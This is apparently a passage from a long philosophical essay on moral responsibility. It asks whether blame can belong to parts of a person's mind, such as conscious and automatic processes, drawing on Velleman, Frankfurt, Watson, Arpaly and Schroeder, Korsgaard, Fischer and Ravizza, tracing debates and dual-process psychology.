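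The driver may be responsible even if none of her parts can be, just as she can read although none of her neurons can. Stairs makes a related point when he asks why the right sort of complex system can't be an agent. A homunculus wouldn't help, he says, because it could have conflicting motives and foggy beliefs just as we do, and we would have to explain how its own parts worked together.

### Velleman's motive in the agent's role

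Velleman's reply starts from an objection to the usual theory of action, on which someone acts when a desire and a belief cause her to move. For example, she walks to the shop because she wants a newspaper and thinks the shop sells them. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), Velleman objects that the theory mentions only events inside the person and leaves out her part in producing the action.

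He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand comments provoke him into sharper and sharper replies, until the two part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had built up beforehand into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this made his replies hurtful. His own desires and beliefs caused the quarrel, yet he is inclined to say that his resentment was speaking, not him.

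The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had tried to supply what was missing with a further desire. On his early account, a person makes a desire her own by wanting it to move her, while an addict who takes heroin without wanting to be moved by his craving is a bystander to his own motives. Gary Watson objected that a person can also fail to identify with this second desire (Speaks 2004, *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*). Adding a third would raise the same question, so Frankfurt's account also faces a regress.

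Velleman looks for a motive that people can't stand back from and assess in this way. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which he also describes as the desire to do what makes sense to oneself. If the driver wonders whether to go along with this desire, she is already looking for a reason, so the desire is already motivating her question. It can also strengthen whichever of her other desires has the better reasons behind it. Velleman concludes that this motive plays the agent's role, although it is only a motive.

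This avoids the regress form of the objection, because a desire can affect what someone does without deciding anything, so it doesn't need a decider inside it. It also stops Frankfurt's regress, because no further desire has to approve the desire to act for reasons.

Velleman's answer to the explanatory form is less secure. Speaks argues that Velleman switches between two desires, when he needs a single desire that is both necessary for agency and able to settle conflicts between reasons. Someone who lost all desire to act for reasons would plausibly no longer be an agent, but that desire can't settle a conflict between two sets of reasons. A desire to act for the *best* reasons could settle it, but people can lose that desire and still be agents.

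Jennifer Hornsby makes a more general objection in *Agency and Alienation*. She says that a mental state that plays the agent's role is "too little too late", because human beings are agents and the states inside them are not. Her example is someone who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys a newspaper before getting on the bus home. This person barely deliberates and expresses no deep values, but her agency is not defective. The distracted driver's trip home was mostly like this, and it would be odd to say that she wasn't really driving until some special motive contributed.

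Hornsby's example counts against requiring a special motive in every ordinary action, but it doesn't support her stronger conclusion that no combination of mental states and events could amount to a person doing something. If that conclusion were true, Velleman's project could not succeed. Speaks's objection shows only that Velleman hasn't yet found the right motive.

The moral form of the objection doesn't apply to Velleman, because he never proposes to blame the motive. If the man who quarrelled with his friend apologises, the apology comes from him, not from his desire to make sense to himself. Velleman denies that a person's mind contains any single thing that is "the self". He thinks that even in the voice of conscience we are speaking to ourselves, not hearing an outside intelligence.

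As Hornsby says about such cases, the emotion is a state of the person, even if he regrets it. If he blamed the quarrel on his resentment, his friend could fairly answer that the resentment was his. Not having noticed it might reduce his blame, as Levy's view about consciousness would suggest, but it doesn't mean the resentment is to blame too. Christine Korsgaard gives the whole agent an even larger role, since she thinks an agent's unity consists in acting as one.

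### What someone who blames a part has to show

The homunculus objection does not rule out explaining people by their parts. Reed discusses the trust game, in which an investor with $12 can pass some of it to an anonymous partner, who receives three times that amount and can send some back. Investors who had inhaled the hormone oxytocin passed on more money and did so more often, but oxytocin had no significant effect on how much their partners returned. This helps to explain why people trust each other without supposing that the hormone, or any area of the brain, trusts anyone. Reed says it is not a fallacy to work out which processes in an organism's organs allow it to function normally.

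Blaming a part of the mind requires more than showing that it can be trained. A near miss with a cyclist might train a driver's habit system to brake at a junction. But a loud noise at the right moment might have the same effect, so braking would not show that the system understood anything about cyclists.

The conscious system is a better candidate, because conscious deliberation does deal with reasons. But it can consider the cyclist's complaint only by using the driver's memory, language and concern for other people. If all of these count as part of the conscious system, it is hard to see how the system differs from the driver, but if none of them do, it probably couldn't understand the complaint.

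A defender could reply that people also depend on things outside themselves. The driver couldn't reason without oxygen, and she learned her language from others, but she is still responsible for what she does. This is a fair point, so the conscious system's dependence on memory and language doesn't by itself show that nobody can blame it. The defender still has to show that the system can answer for itself separately from the driver. When the cyclist complains, he gets one explanation and perhaps one apology, and nothing in the exchange suggests that two parties are answering him.

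One human being might sometimes contain two agents who can be blamed. After surgery that separates the brain's hemispheres, or in someone with multiple personalities, one hemisphere or personality might be able to grasp reasons and answer for itself while the other could not speak for it. If so, blaming it would not mean imagining a small person inside the head, because it would have the abilities that make blame appropriate.

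## Does feedback between conscious and automatic processes rule out dividing the blame?

Someone who blames a part of the mind has to show that the part can answer for itself. Even if the conscious system and the habit system could both do this, it would be hard to divide the blame between them, because each is partly a product of the other. A driver learns to drive by thinking about every gear change, and her automatic processes then affect what she notices and thinks about at the wheel. If her habits take her through a red light, it seems arbitrary to blame the habits and not the thinking that trained them. A holist could conclude that only the driver herself is to blame.

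This argument from feedback depends on how closely the processes shape each other, and on whether two things that shape each other can still bear responsibility separately.

### How each kind of process shapes the other

Practice turns deliberate actions into habits. Setman (2022), in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, quotes Joshua Greene's example of a rat that finds cheese after turning right out of a red room. The next time, it feels an urge to turn right because it has attached a value to that action. Another rat might build a mental map of the maze, including where the cheese is, and use it to work out a route. Experimenters can tell the two kinds of learning apart by making the reward worthless to the rat. A rat that presses a lever out of habit keeps pressing when it is no longer hungry, while a rat with a model of the situation knows that the lever only brings food and can stop.

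In people, habitual and goal-directed control are harder to separate. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that the same action may come from a habit, a current goal or both, so behaviour alone doesn't reveal the source. In early theories the two controllers competed, and later theories added a mechanism that balances them according to their reliability.

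Habits can also form without a decision to acquire them. In *Habit learning is associated with efficiently controlled network dynamics* (2025), two macaque monkeys looked around a grid of nine dots, one of which the experimenters secretly baited on each trial. The monkeys could look at the dots in any order, but over 60 to 180 sessions their eye movements settled into habits.

Conscious correction can change a habit. *Automatic and Controlled Processes in Behavioural Control* (Corr, 2010) uses a cybernetic model from personality psychology to describe how. The model treats behaviour as a system that corrects itself through feedback. In this model, the brain predicts what will happen next and compares the prediction with what does happen. While the two match, automatic routines run uninterrupted. A mismatch produces an error signal, which brings in slower, controlled processing that is often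 conscious. This processing comes too late to start the reaction, but sometimes in time to stop it. It can also adjust the "weights" that determine the automatic response, so that the person reacts differently next time. For example, a driver who gets a fright at a new traffic light may think about what went wrong, and on the next trip her foot may lift off the accelerator sooner.

Corr describes an experiment in which participants saw a word such as HOUSE and then had to complete HOU__ with a different ending, such as HOUND. They did this easily when the word stayed on the screen for 150 milliseconds. When it appeared for only 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to recognise it, they tended to write HOUSE anyway. Awareness of the word apparently let them suppress the response it had prompted.

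Corr infers that conscious processing comes too late to start an action from Libet's timings, whose interpretation is in doubt for reasons given earlier. But the feedback requires only that errors attract controlled processing and that this processing changes later reactions. Both could be true even if conscious processing sometimes comes early enough to start an action.

Automatic processes in turn influence conscious thought. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an online essay, argues, much as Frankish does, that deliberate thinking consists largely of automatic steps. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 might start with 10 times 24, get the answer without effort, and hold it in working memory while doing the rest. The essay quotes the psychologist Jonathan Evans, who compares the systems behind deliberate reasoning to "ad hoc committees" and thinks a rapid, preconscious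 process has to assemble them.

Automatic processes may determine whether deliberation corrects an intuition or only defends it. *The Dual Process model* describes a revised dual-process theory in which a problem can trigger several intuitions at once, some of them logical. If another intuition is almost as strong as the strongest one, the person is more likely to think again and overrule the strongest. If she doesn't overrule it, she uses any deliberation to justify it. Someone who checks a mistaken judgement may therefore end up with better arguments for it.

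### One process or two?

Some recent research suggests there may not be two processes to divide the blame between. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, asked 128 people to draw conclusions from uncertain cues, either intuitively or deliberately. The instructions substantially changed how long participants took and how conscious their decisions felt. But a single model, in which pieces of information activate and inhibit one another until a decision emerges, accounted for both kinds of decision.

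Brain imaging has not found a clear boundary either. In *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which tasks from dual-process research engaged a prefrontal control network, but the difference between the two kinds of thinking remained ambiguous. They suggest that both may use the same circuits. In their model, the two kinds of thinking reduce an error in different ways. Type 1 adjusts neural activity until it satisfies a condition, as a heater warms a room to the set temperature. Type 2 changes the condition, as someone might turn down the thermostat.

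If conscious and automatic thinking are two ways of using one mechanism, dividing the blame between them makes as little sense as dividing it between a driver's fast driving and her slow driving. But a task about uncertain cues shows little about habits such as steering, which people practise for years. Conscious and automatic thinking may also be two processes that share most of their circuits. So it is worth asking what would follow if they were distinct.

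### Dividing twenty bad decisions

Suppose a recruiter makes 100 hiring decisions a month. An automatic bias would tip 40 of them towards the worse candidate. She consciously checks her decisions and corrects half of those 40, so 20 go wrong.

One could try to divide the blame by counting how many of the 20 mistakes each process accounts for. Without the bias she would have made no mistakes, so the bias seems to account for all 20. But perfect checking would also have prevented every mistake, so the lapses in checking seem to account for all 20 as well. The two shares add up to 40 mistakes, twice as many as she made.

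Averaging would not repair this, because it would give the bias and the poor checking equal shares of the blame whatever the numbers were. Suppose we start with a recruiter who has no bias and checks perfectly, and add the two faults one at a time. Whichever fault comes first does no harm, because perfect checking catches every biased choice, and without a bias there is nothing to catch. The second fault adds all 20 mistakes, so averaging over the two orders gives each fault ten. The split would be the same for a recruiter whose bias tips 80 decisions and who catches three quarters of them, and for one whose bias tips 20 and who never checks. Both make 20 mistakes, but the first has a very strong bias and the second takes no care at all.

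The shares don't add up because the number of mistakes is the 40 decisions the bias tips multiplied by the half of them she misses. Asking how much of that number comes from the bias is like asking how much of a floor's area comes from its length. The shares wouldn't add up even if the bias and the checking never affected each other.

Because of feedback, one month's decisions may not show everything the checking has achieved. Suppose that each month of checking weakens the bias by a tenth, so that it would tip 40 decisions in the first month, 36 in the second and, on average, 32.4 in the third. If the recruiter still catches half, her mistakes fall from 20 to 18 to 16.2. An auditor who saw only the third month would credit the checking with preventing 16.2 mistakes. Without any checking, however, 40 decisions would have gone wrong that month, so the checking prevented 23.8. The auditor misses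 the other 7.6 because earlier checking had weakened the bias, so it no longer tipped those decisions. A second recruiter, whose bias had always tipped 32.4 decisions a month, could have an identical third month without having improved.

Even the labels may change. After a year, the checking may have become a habit, and the auditor would then list it as an automatic process.

These calculations concern the causes of mistakes, but blame need not be divided according to causes. Someone could instead blame each process according to how badly it did its job. For example, checking a file properly may be easier than losing a bias, so lapses in checking might deserve more blame. Anyone who uses feedback to rule out dividing the blame must also show that this method fails.

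### Two people who shape each other

Suppose instead that the recruiter only drafts the decisions and a colleague reviews them. Her bias would tip 40 decisions, but he catches half, so 20 go wrong. His comments weaken her bias by a tenth each month, and her mistakes teach him what to look for. The numbers and the feedback are the same as before, but the recruiter and her colleague are two people, and each can be to blame for the mistakes.

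So feedback alone can't show that there is only one bearer of responsibility, but it does count against fixed shares in both cases. If the colleague was careless, the employer can blame him for all 20 mistakes without blaming the recruiter any less. By contrast, if the rejected candidates are owed £20,000 in total, the two people's payments should add up to that amount. People may expect shares of blame to add up because they are thinking of debts like this, but how much the recruiter is to blame depends on what she did, what she knew and what she could control.

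The holist therefore has to identify a difference between the recruiter's two processes and the two colleagues. A plausible one is how tightly the processes are connected.

### Rooms and cubicles

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside each subsystem. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on their aggregate behavior but very little on their internal details.

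Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. In a table of how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles, the large numbers fall into square blocks, one for each room, and every number outside the blocks is below some threshold ε.

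The two colleagues are like two rooms in that a great deal happens inside each of them while they exchange only a few remarks a day. On a given afternoon, the recruiter forms her opinions almost independently of her colleague. Over the months, his criticism affects her mainly through its overall pattern.

The recruiter's conscious and automatic processes seem too closely connected to count as separate parts. Her bias weakens slowly, which suggests some separation, but the two kinds of process also interact much faster. To check a single file, she has to understand the words in it, remember the other candidates and sense that something is wrong, and automatic processes do much of that work within seconds. Some habits are more separate. The rat that keeps pressing the lever when it isn't hungry has a habit that its present needs don't affect, at least for a while. So how far a mind divides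 into separate parts may depend on which habit we consider, and a well-practised routine seems a better candidate for a separate part than the conscious system as a whole.

Simon's test can't settle the question alone. We have to choose how small ε must be, and a stricter choice leaves fewer separate parts. The test also finds parts of many sizes. Employees of one department interact more with one another than with the rest of the firm, so the department is a room too, and the colleagues are cubicles inside it. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that causes may not combine proportionally. If they don't, a link that carries very little may still decide the outcome. The hunch that makes the recruiter reopen a file is a small signal, but whether she corrects the mistake may depend on it.

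A separate part need not bear responsibility. The rooms in Simon's building are nearly independent, but we don't blame a room for being cold. To divide responsibility between two bearers, we must be able to tell their conduct apart, which requires some independence, and each must be able to recognise reasons and respond to them. The colleagues meet both conditions. A rat's lever habit has some independence but apparently can't grasp reasons. The recruiter's conscious system can, but it has little independence.

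Tight connection doesn't establish the holist's positive claim either. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) discuss the proposal that an agent is a system so interconnected that taking it apart makes no sense. They object that this does not explain how the whole could cause anything beyond what its interacting parts cause. A storm's winds, pressure and moisture also constantly affect one another, but a storm isn't an agent. The recruiter differs from the storm in being able to take account of a candidate's complaint.

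### Tracing and its limits

If checking changes a bias over months, we may have to trace the blame for today's decision back to what the recruiter did earlier, as with the driver who knows she has seizures and drives anyway. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, give the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian while driving home. He may have had no control by then, but he had control over his drinking and could be expected to know what it might lead to. Both conditions have to hold at the time to which we trace the blame.

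Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that the knowledge condition is often not met. His best-known example is Jeff, who at 15 notices that rude boys seem to do well with girls and trains himself to behave like them until rudeness becomes his character. Years later, as a manager, he lays off a group of long-serving employees callously, without a thought. He seems to be to blame, but at 15 he could not have foreseen that he would one day dismiss anybody. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, revise the knowledge condition or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

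Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff only had to be able to foresee treating some people badly as a result of his new character, not the dismissals themselves, just as a drinker need not know exactly what he will do when drunk. They also doubt that Jeff lacked control as a manager, because a habit can respond to reasons and we usually assume that rude people can restrain themselves. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, also thinks that a closer look at the knowledge condition makes the problem much less serious. Seth Shabo has since answered with cases in which people seem responsible for more than they could have foreseen.

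The reply to Vargas is convincing about Jeff, who chose to become rude. But the recruiter may never have chosen her bias, which could have grown out of years of one-sided news reports, as the monkeys' habits grew out of looking at dots. If so, we can trace the blame only to the occasions when she failed to correct the bias, which might include last month, when she left files unchecked. She could easily have foreseen that skipping the checks would let biased decisions through.

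Other critics reject tracing altogether. In *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song*, Agule (2016) considers Odysseus, who deliberately incapacitated himself so that he could sail safely past the Sirens. If this had left him unable to avoid doing some wrong, through bad luck, he would not have been to blame. Tracing seems to imply that he would be, because he was responsible for his own incapacity. Agule prefers to hold people responsible for their earlier wrongdoing and its foreseeable consequences. On this view, a drunk driver is to blame for an accident because getting drunk was reckless, whereas Odysseus did nothing wrong by incapacitating himself.

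A defender of tracing could add that the earlier act must itself have been wrong, but that would leave little to disagree about. Flummer, in *In Defense of Tracing*, answers earlier critics who argued that recklessness and negligence fully explain the blame in such cases. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, rejects accounts that trace all culpable ignorance to an earlier choice, because he thinks they define control too narrowly, and bases control on a person's capacities instead. On such a view, the recruiter could be to blame simply because she was able to notice the bias in the file in front of her.

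Someone who wants to blame only the conscious system could also use tracing, and say that this system skipped the checks. But whether it occurred to the recruiter to check may have depended on whether an automatic process flagged the file as doubtful, and earlier checking may have trained that process. Tracing the causes back therefore leads through both kinds of process repeatedly. If we are asking what the recruiter should have done, we can stop at last month's unchecked files, because she had a reason to check them and could have done so. But there may be no natural place to stop if we want to know which process started the chain of causes.

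### Can blame retrain intuition?

Blame is a kind of feedback, and Setman argues that this helps explain why people can be responsible for what their intuitions do. He starts from the philosopher Peter Railton's view that intuitions can respond to reasons. Many people feel that playing Russian roulette is wrong even when nobody gets hurt, but struggle to say why. Railton suggests that the feeling reflects what they have learned about how such risks usually turn out, even though they can't state it. If he is right, people can recognise some reasons without conscious deliberation.

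Greene objects that an intuition is only as reliable as the experience that trained it. Someone who has seen members of another ethnic group mostly in crime reports has learned from a biased sample. Setman adds that even if good training could have made this person's intuitions reliable, that doesn't show the person is to blame when bad training has made them unreliable.

A partial answer is that people can arrange their surroundings so as to control what they can't control directly. Philosophers call this *ecological control*. Setman imagines Judie, who hires someone with a white-sounding name over a better-qualified black candidate because of an implicit bias. She might not have been able to switch off the bias, but she could have learned about it and removed the names from the applications. (Whether people are to blame for such biases at all is a question for a later section.)

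Setman thinks Judie is to blame, but he doubts that her earlier failure explains why. Something must have caused that failure, perhaps laziness. If she couldn't have overcome her laziness, it excuses her. If she could have, something must explain why she didn't, and we can ask whether she could have overcome that too. The chain of explanations either goes on forever or ends in something she couldn't have overcome.

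This regress is less of a problem if we accept Morse's view that a cause is not automatically an excuse. Laziness that Judie was able to resist would then explain her failure without excusing it, and we wouldn't need to trace it to an earlier failure. But anyone who gives this reply still has to say why some explanations excuse and others don't.

Setman takes an answer from Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, who think a person's ability to respond to reasons depends partly on her audience, because knowing that other people expect something of her can make her more attentive. The recruiter who catches half of her tipped decisions on her own might catch three quarters if she expects colleagues to ask about them. McGeer and Pettit conclude that a cause of failure excuses only if holding people responsible is unlikely to counteract it. Blame can make people less careless, for example, but it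 can't prevent a seizure. Setman thinks blame can train the intuitive responses themselves, so Judie wouldn't have to replace her intuitions with conscious reasoning.

Blaming an innocent person might also make her more careful, but that wouldn't make her guilty. Setman's account avoids this problem because Judie must have failed to act on good reasons before the effects of blame are considered. He also says these effects matter because they build the capacity that responsibility requires, not simply because better behaviour is good. Someone who doesn't care what anyone thinks is a harder case. McGeer and Pettit could still hold him responsible, since their test depends on what a community assumes about a kind of failing, not on whether blame will work on him. But blaming him wouldn't build any capacity.

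On this account, there is a practical reason to blame Judie rather than her bias, because she can change how she reads applications, and in time her automatic responses may change too. But complaining to a manager may improve the work of a whole office even if the manager was not the only person at fault. Unlike the office staff, Judie's bias could not have understood a complaint even if one had reached it.

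## What makes an action the whole agent's own?

Suppose a muscle spasm jerks Judie's hand and knocks a candidate's application into the bin. He loses his chance of an interview, just as he does when her bias leads her to reject him. Judie consciously chose neither result, and both began in her body or brain. A holist about agents says that only Judie could be responsible for either, so the holist must explain why the rejection is something she did and the spasm is only something that happened to her.

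Coming from a person's desires does not seem enough to make an action her own, because an addict's craving is also a desire, and he may fight it as he would fight an attacker. Philosophers have therefore looked for a further condition. Velleman, as described earlier, appeals to the desire to act for reasons. Others appeal to the person's values, or to how the action fits with the rest of her mind. If her values make an action hers, it may seem natural to conclude that her values are what we should blame.

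### Desires and values

In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt compares three people who are addicted to the same drug and can't resist it. Watson (1982) reprinted the essay in the collection *Free Will*, along with his own reply.

The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this last desire a *second-order volition*, which means wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

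According to Frankfurt, an unwilling addict can say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own, although both of his conflicting desires are literally his. A willing addict's will isn't free either, because he would act on his craving whatever he thought of it. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, because he has made the craving his own.

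Watson objects that someone could be as indifferent to her second-order volitions as the wanton is to his cravings. Frankfurt had anticipated this, and said that a person who commits herself decisively to a desire has also settled any question about her higher-order desires. Watson replies that her commitment, rather than a higher-order desire, then makes the desire her own. He adds that people usually commit themselves to courses of action. They ask what is most worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on.

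Watson therefore looks to what a person values. He describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees any good in what they want, even one that other considerations outweigh. A person's *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, together with her beliefs, leads her to judge what is best to do. Her *motivational system* is whatever moves her to act. She acts freely when her values determine what she does. She can reject one value because of others, but she can't stand back from all of them at once. She would have nothing left to judge them by, so Watson's account has a better stopping point than Frankfurt's.

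But if the squash player does hit his opponent, we blame him, even though he sees nothing good in it. Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, gives the similar example of someone who may want not to be moved by spite towards an ex-lover and still be responsible for acting out of jealousy. Watson admits in a note that his distinction doesn't separate weakness of will from compulsion, and blame depends heavily on that difference. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, list negligence and whims as further problems. The distracted driver neither wanted to run the red light nor thought it a good idea, yet she may well be to blame for it.

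### Huckleberry Finn

Acting against one's values can also be admirable. In Mark Twain's 1884 novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a runaway is stealing from the owner, and he sets out to turn Jim in. When two armed men ask who is on his raft, he lets them think it is his father, sick with smallpox. He then reproaches himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

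Philosophers call acting against one's better judgement *akrasia*. They call it *inverse akrasia* when the judgement is wrong and the action right, as in Huck's case. On Frankfurt's account, Huck wants to be moved by his conscience but isn't, so protecting Jim is not his own action, just as taking the drug is not the unwilling addict's. On Watson's account, Huck's considered judgement favours handing Jim over, and his sympathy keeps him from acting on it. Both accounts seem to imply that he deserves no credit for saving Jim.

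Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, think he deserves credit. On their view, a person deserves more praise for a good action, or more blame for a bad one, the better the beliefs and desires behind it fit into her whole personality. Whitaker (2017), in *Owning Our Implicit Attitudes*, sets out the two conditions for a good fit. The belief or desire must be deep, meaning that it strongly influences what she does and is hard to change, and it must not oppose her other deep beliefs and desires. Only morally relevant beliefs and desires count. A sexist manager's belief that women belong at home affects how much blame he deserves for not hiring them, but his belief that throwing out their applications is the easiest way to avoid hiring them does not.

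Huck's concern for Jim seems deep, since it survives his own arguments against it. But it conflicts with his belief about stealing, which is also deep. So the concern fits his personality imperfectly, and he deserves some praise, though less than someone whose convictions and sympathies both favoured Jim. One might object that Huck deserves more praise, because he had more to overcome. Arpaly and Schroeder could accept this, since they say only that fit increases praise when other things are equal, but then the praise he deserves also depends on something other than fit.

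The end of the novel makes Huck harder to judge. When Jim is held prisoner on a farm, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's absurdly elaborate escape plan, which keeps Jim locked up much longer than necessary. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that this conduct is hard to square with Arpaly's reading of Huck. Arpaly and Schroeder could conclude that his concern for Jim was shallower than it looked on the raft. But we rarely know as much about the people we praise or blame as readers know about Huck.

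Another response to Huck's case is that his real self is what he cares about, not what he consciously endorses. According to *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, several recent philosophers take this route, and Arpaly and Schroeder's criticism mainly targets older theories that rely on endorsement. But if Huck had obeyed his conscience and handed Jim over, this view implies that the betrayal would not have been his own, which seems wrong. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that both his conscience and his sympathy belong to him, so he would be to blame, though less than a slave-catcher who felt no sympathy.

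Their view has more trouble with wrongs that are out of character. A bookkeeper who has been honest for thirty years might steal from a client on an impulse that conflicts with everything else she cares about. On this view she deserves less blame than a habitual thief, which is plausible. But if her impulse were shallow enough, she would deserve hardly any blame, even if she spent an afternoon altering the accounts. So how well an action fits someone's personality seems to be a better guide to what the action reveals about her than to whether she is responsible for it.

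### Korsgaard's constitution

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Christine Korsgaard (2008) objects to what she calls the Combat Model of the mind, which she attributes to David Hume. In this model, reason and passion are independent forces struggling for control. Whichever wins, the resulting action seems to be the work of a force inside the person, while the person herself is only the place where the forces fight. This makes it hard to see how a person could do anything at all.

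Her alternative, the Constitutional Model, compares a person to a country. If one citizen throws a stone over the border, his country hasn't attacked its neighbour. If the government declares war by the proper procedure, the whole country is at war, including the citizens who voted against it. Likewise, passion might suggest hitting an opponent, but reason has to decide whether to do it. An action belongs to the person because it comes from her constitution, and so from her as a whole.

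Korsgaard finds this model in Plato, whose *Republic* compares the parts of the soul to the classes of a city and says that a soul or a city is just if every part does its own work. She also finds it in Kant, although she says in *Self-Constitution* that people commonly misread him as thinking that reason and inclination fight for control. On her reading, an inclination gives a person something to consider rather than pushing them into acting, and they act on it only by taking it as a reason.

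Watson also appeals to Plato, but for the distinction between "independent sources of motivation" that Korsgaard rejects. If the squash player hits his opponent, then on Watson's account his own will has stopped him from doing what he values. On Korsgaard's account, he let his anger settle what to do, and letting it do so was something he did. Her description fits better with our readiness to blame him. It fits the unwilling addict less well, since he seems to be overpowered by his desire rather than to let it win.

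Korsgaard also says that a good action is one chosen in a way that unifies the person. A bad action would then unify people less, and if that makes it less their own, wrongdoers would be less responsible than people who behave well. Korsgaard could reply that acting at all takes less unity than acting well, just as a country with a bad constitution can still go to war. She would still have to say how much unity acting takes, and the answer matters most when we are unsure whether to excuse someone.

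In later work on Aristotle, Korsgaard argues that an agent makes herself into the particular agent she is by living up to certain standards, and that Aristotle can't explain moral responsibility because his virtues don't work this way. But many people have had little chance to shape themselves. Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up admiring his father and, once in power, has people tortured on a whim. He wholeheartedly approves of being this sort of person. Wolf thinks his actions express his deepest self, but that he is not responsible for them, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong.

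Faraci and Shoemaker tested this judgement on university students, who rated JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "somewhat blameworthy". His average rating was 5.8 when the story didn't mention his childhood and 4.77 when it described an upbringing like the one Wolf imagines, cut off from the outside world. The students didn't excuse JoJo as Wolf does, but they blamed him less, even though he endorsed his actions just as fully in both stories. This suggests that people also care whether a wrongdoer could have recognised the reasons against what he did.

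### Why assess a mechanism and not the agent?

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose idea of guidance control came up in connection with Levy, think responsibility depends on whether the *mechanism* behind an action, meaning the way the action came about, can respond to reasons. They test the mechanism rather than the agent because of an argument that Frankfurt made two years before his essay on the addicts.

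Frankfurt (1969) attacked the principle that nobody is morally responsible for an action unless he could have acted differently. Suppose a witness decides to lie in court because someone has bribed him. Unknown to him, a surgeon has put a device in his brain that would make him lie if he showed any sign of being about to tell the truth. He never shows one, so the device does nothing. He could not have told the truth, but he seems entirely to blame for lying. As Greenspan notes, the agents in Frankfurt's original examples act for "reasons of their own", and the extra cause makes no difference to what they do.

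This is a problem for anyone who says an agent is responsible only if he would have acted differently given a good enough reason. Suppose the lie would have sent the witness's sister to prison. He would have started to tell the truth, the device would have switched on, and he would have lied anyway. So the witness apparently fails the test, although he is to blame.

Fischer and Ravizza avoid this result by considering the mechanism that produced the lie, which was the witness's ordinary deliberation. If we keep that mechanism the same and add the threat to his sister, it leads him to tell the truth. In the version where the device switches on, a different mechanism operates, so that version isn't evidence about his ordinary deliberation. The witness is therefore responsible, even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

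The drawback is that we now need to know where one mechanism ends and another begins. If the distracted driver's mechanism was her habit of steering while her mind was elsewhere, it may have been unable to respond to the red light. If it was her driving as a whole, it included her tendency to return to full awareness when something significant happens, so it was responsive. A very narrow description could make anyone's mechanism unresponsive. If the mechanism behind the witness's lie was deliberation with exactly the beliefs and desires he had, it may always lead to the same lie. Fischer and Ravizza don't give a general rule for choosing a description. They assume that each action has one mechanism that is natural to pick out. Taylor (2010), in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, objects that our intuitions about mechanisms are spurious.

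Taylor also thinks Fischer and Ravizza's theory handles addictions and compulsions badly. They hold that a mechanism that reacts to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason. Alfred Mele's counterexample is a man with agoraphobia so severe that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. His mechanism would react to the fire, so on this theory he may be responsible for missing a wedding that terror kept him from attending.

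Michael McKenna, David Brink and Dana Nelkin assess the agent instead. Brink and Nelkin ask whether a wrongdoer was able to recognise the reasons against what she did and guide her conduct by them, and whether her situation gave her a fair opportunity to do so. This makes the driver's case simpler, because we don't have to decide which of her processes was controlling the car before we ask whether she was able to notice the light.

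Someone who assesses agents can answer the case of the witness by pointing out that the device never affects him. He can weigh reasons and act on them as well as anyone. The device would only stop him from using that ability, just as shutting a piano's lid would stop a pianist from playing without taking away her skill.

But the agent version still faces some questions about what to keep the same. Kenneth Parks, who killed his mother-in-law while apparently sleepwalking, responded to reasons when he was awake. To excuse him, we have to consider him as he was that night, asleep, yet in the witness's case we ignore the device. We can justify treating the two differently because deep sleep takes away a person's ability to recognise reasons and an idle device does not. The agent version can therefore explain its choice by what the person was able to do, whereas the mechanism version has to rely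 on what seems a natural way to divide up processes.

### Actions a person would disown

Taylor argues that a person can meet Frankfurt's conditions and Fischer and Ravizza's and still not be responsible for an action because its cause is hidden from her. He imagines Samantha, based on the seminarians described earlier, who walks past a man slumped in a doorway because someone has just told her she is late. At the time she accepts the action as her own. But if she learned that she would have stopped had nobody told her she was late, she would be shocked and would disown the action.

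Taylor calls such causes *subverting*. An action's causes are subverting if the person, knowing them all, would not accept the action as her own. He thinks her better-informed verdict is a more reliable guide to whether the action is really hers, so Samantha isn't directly responsible for walking past. She could still be responsible through something she did earlier, if she could have foreseen where it would lead.

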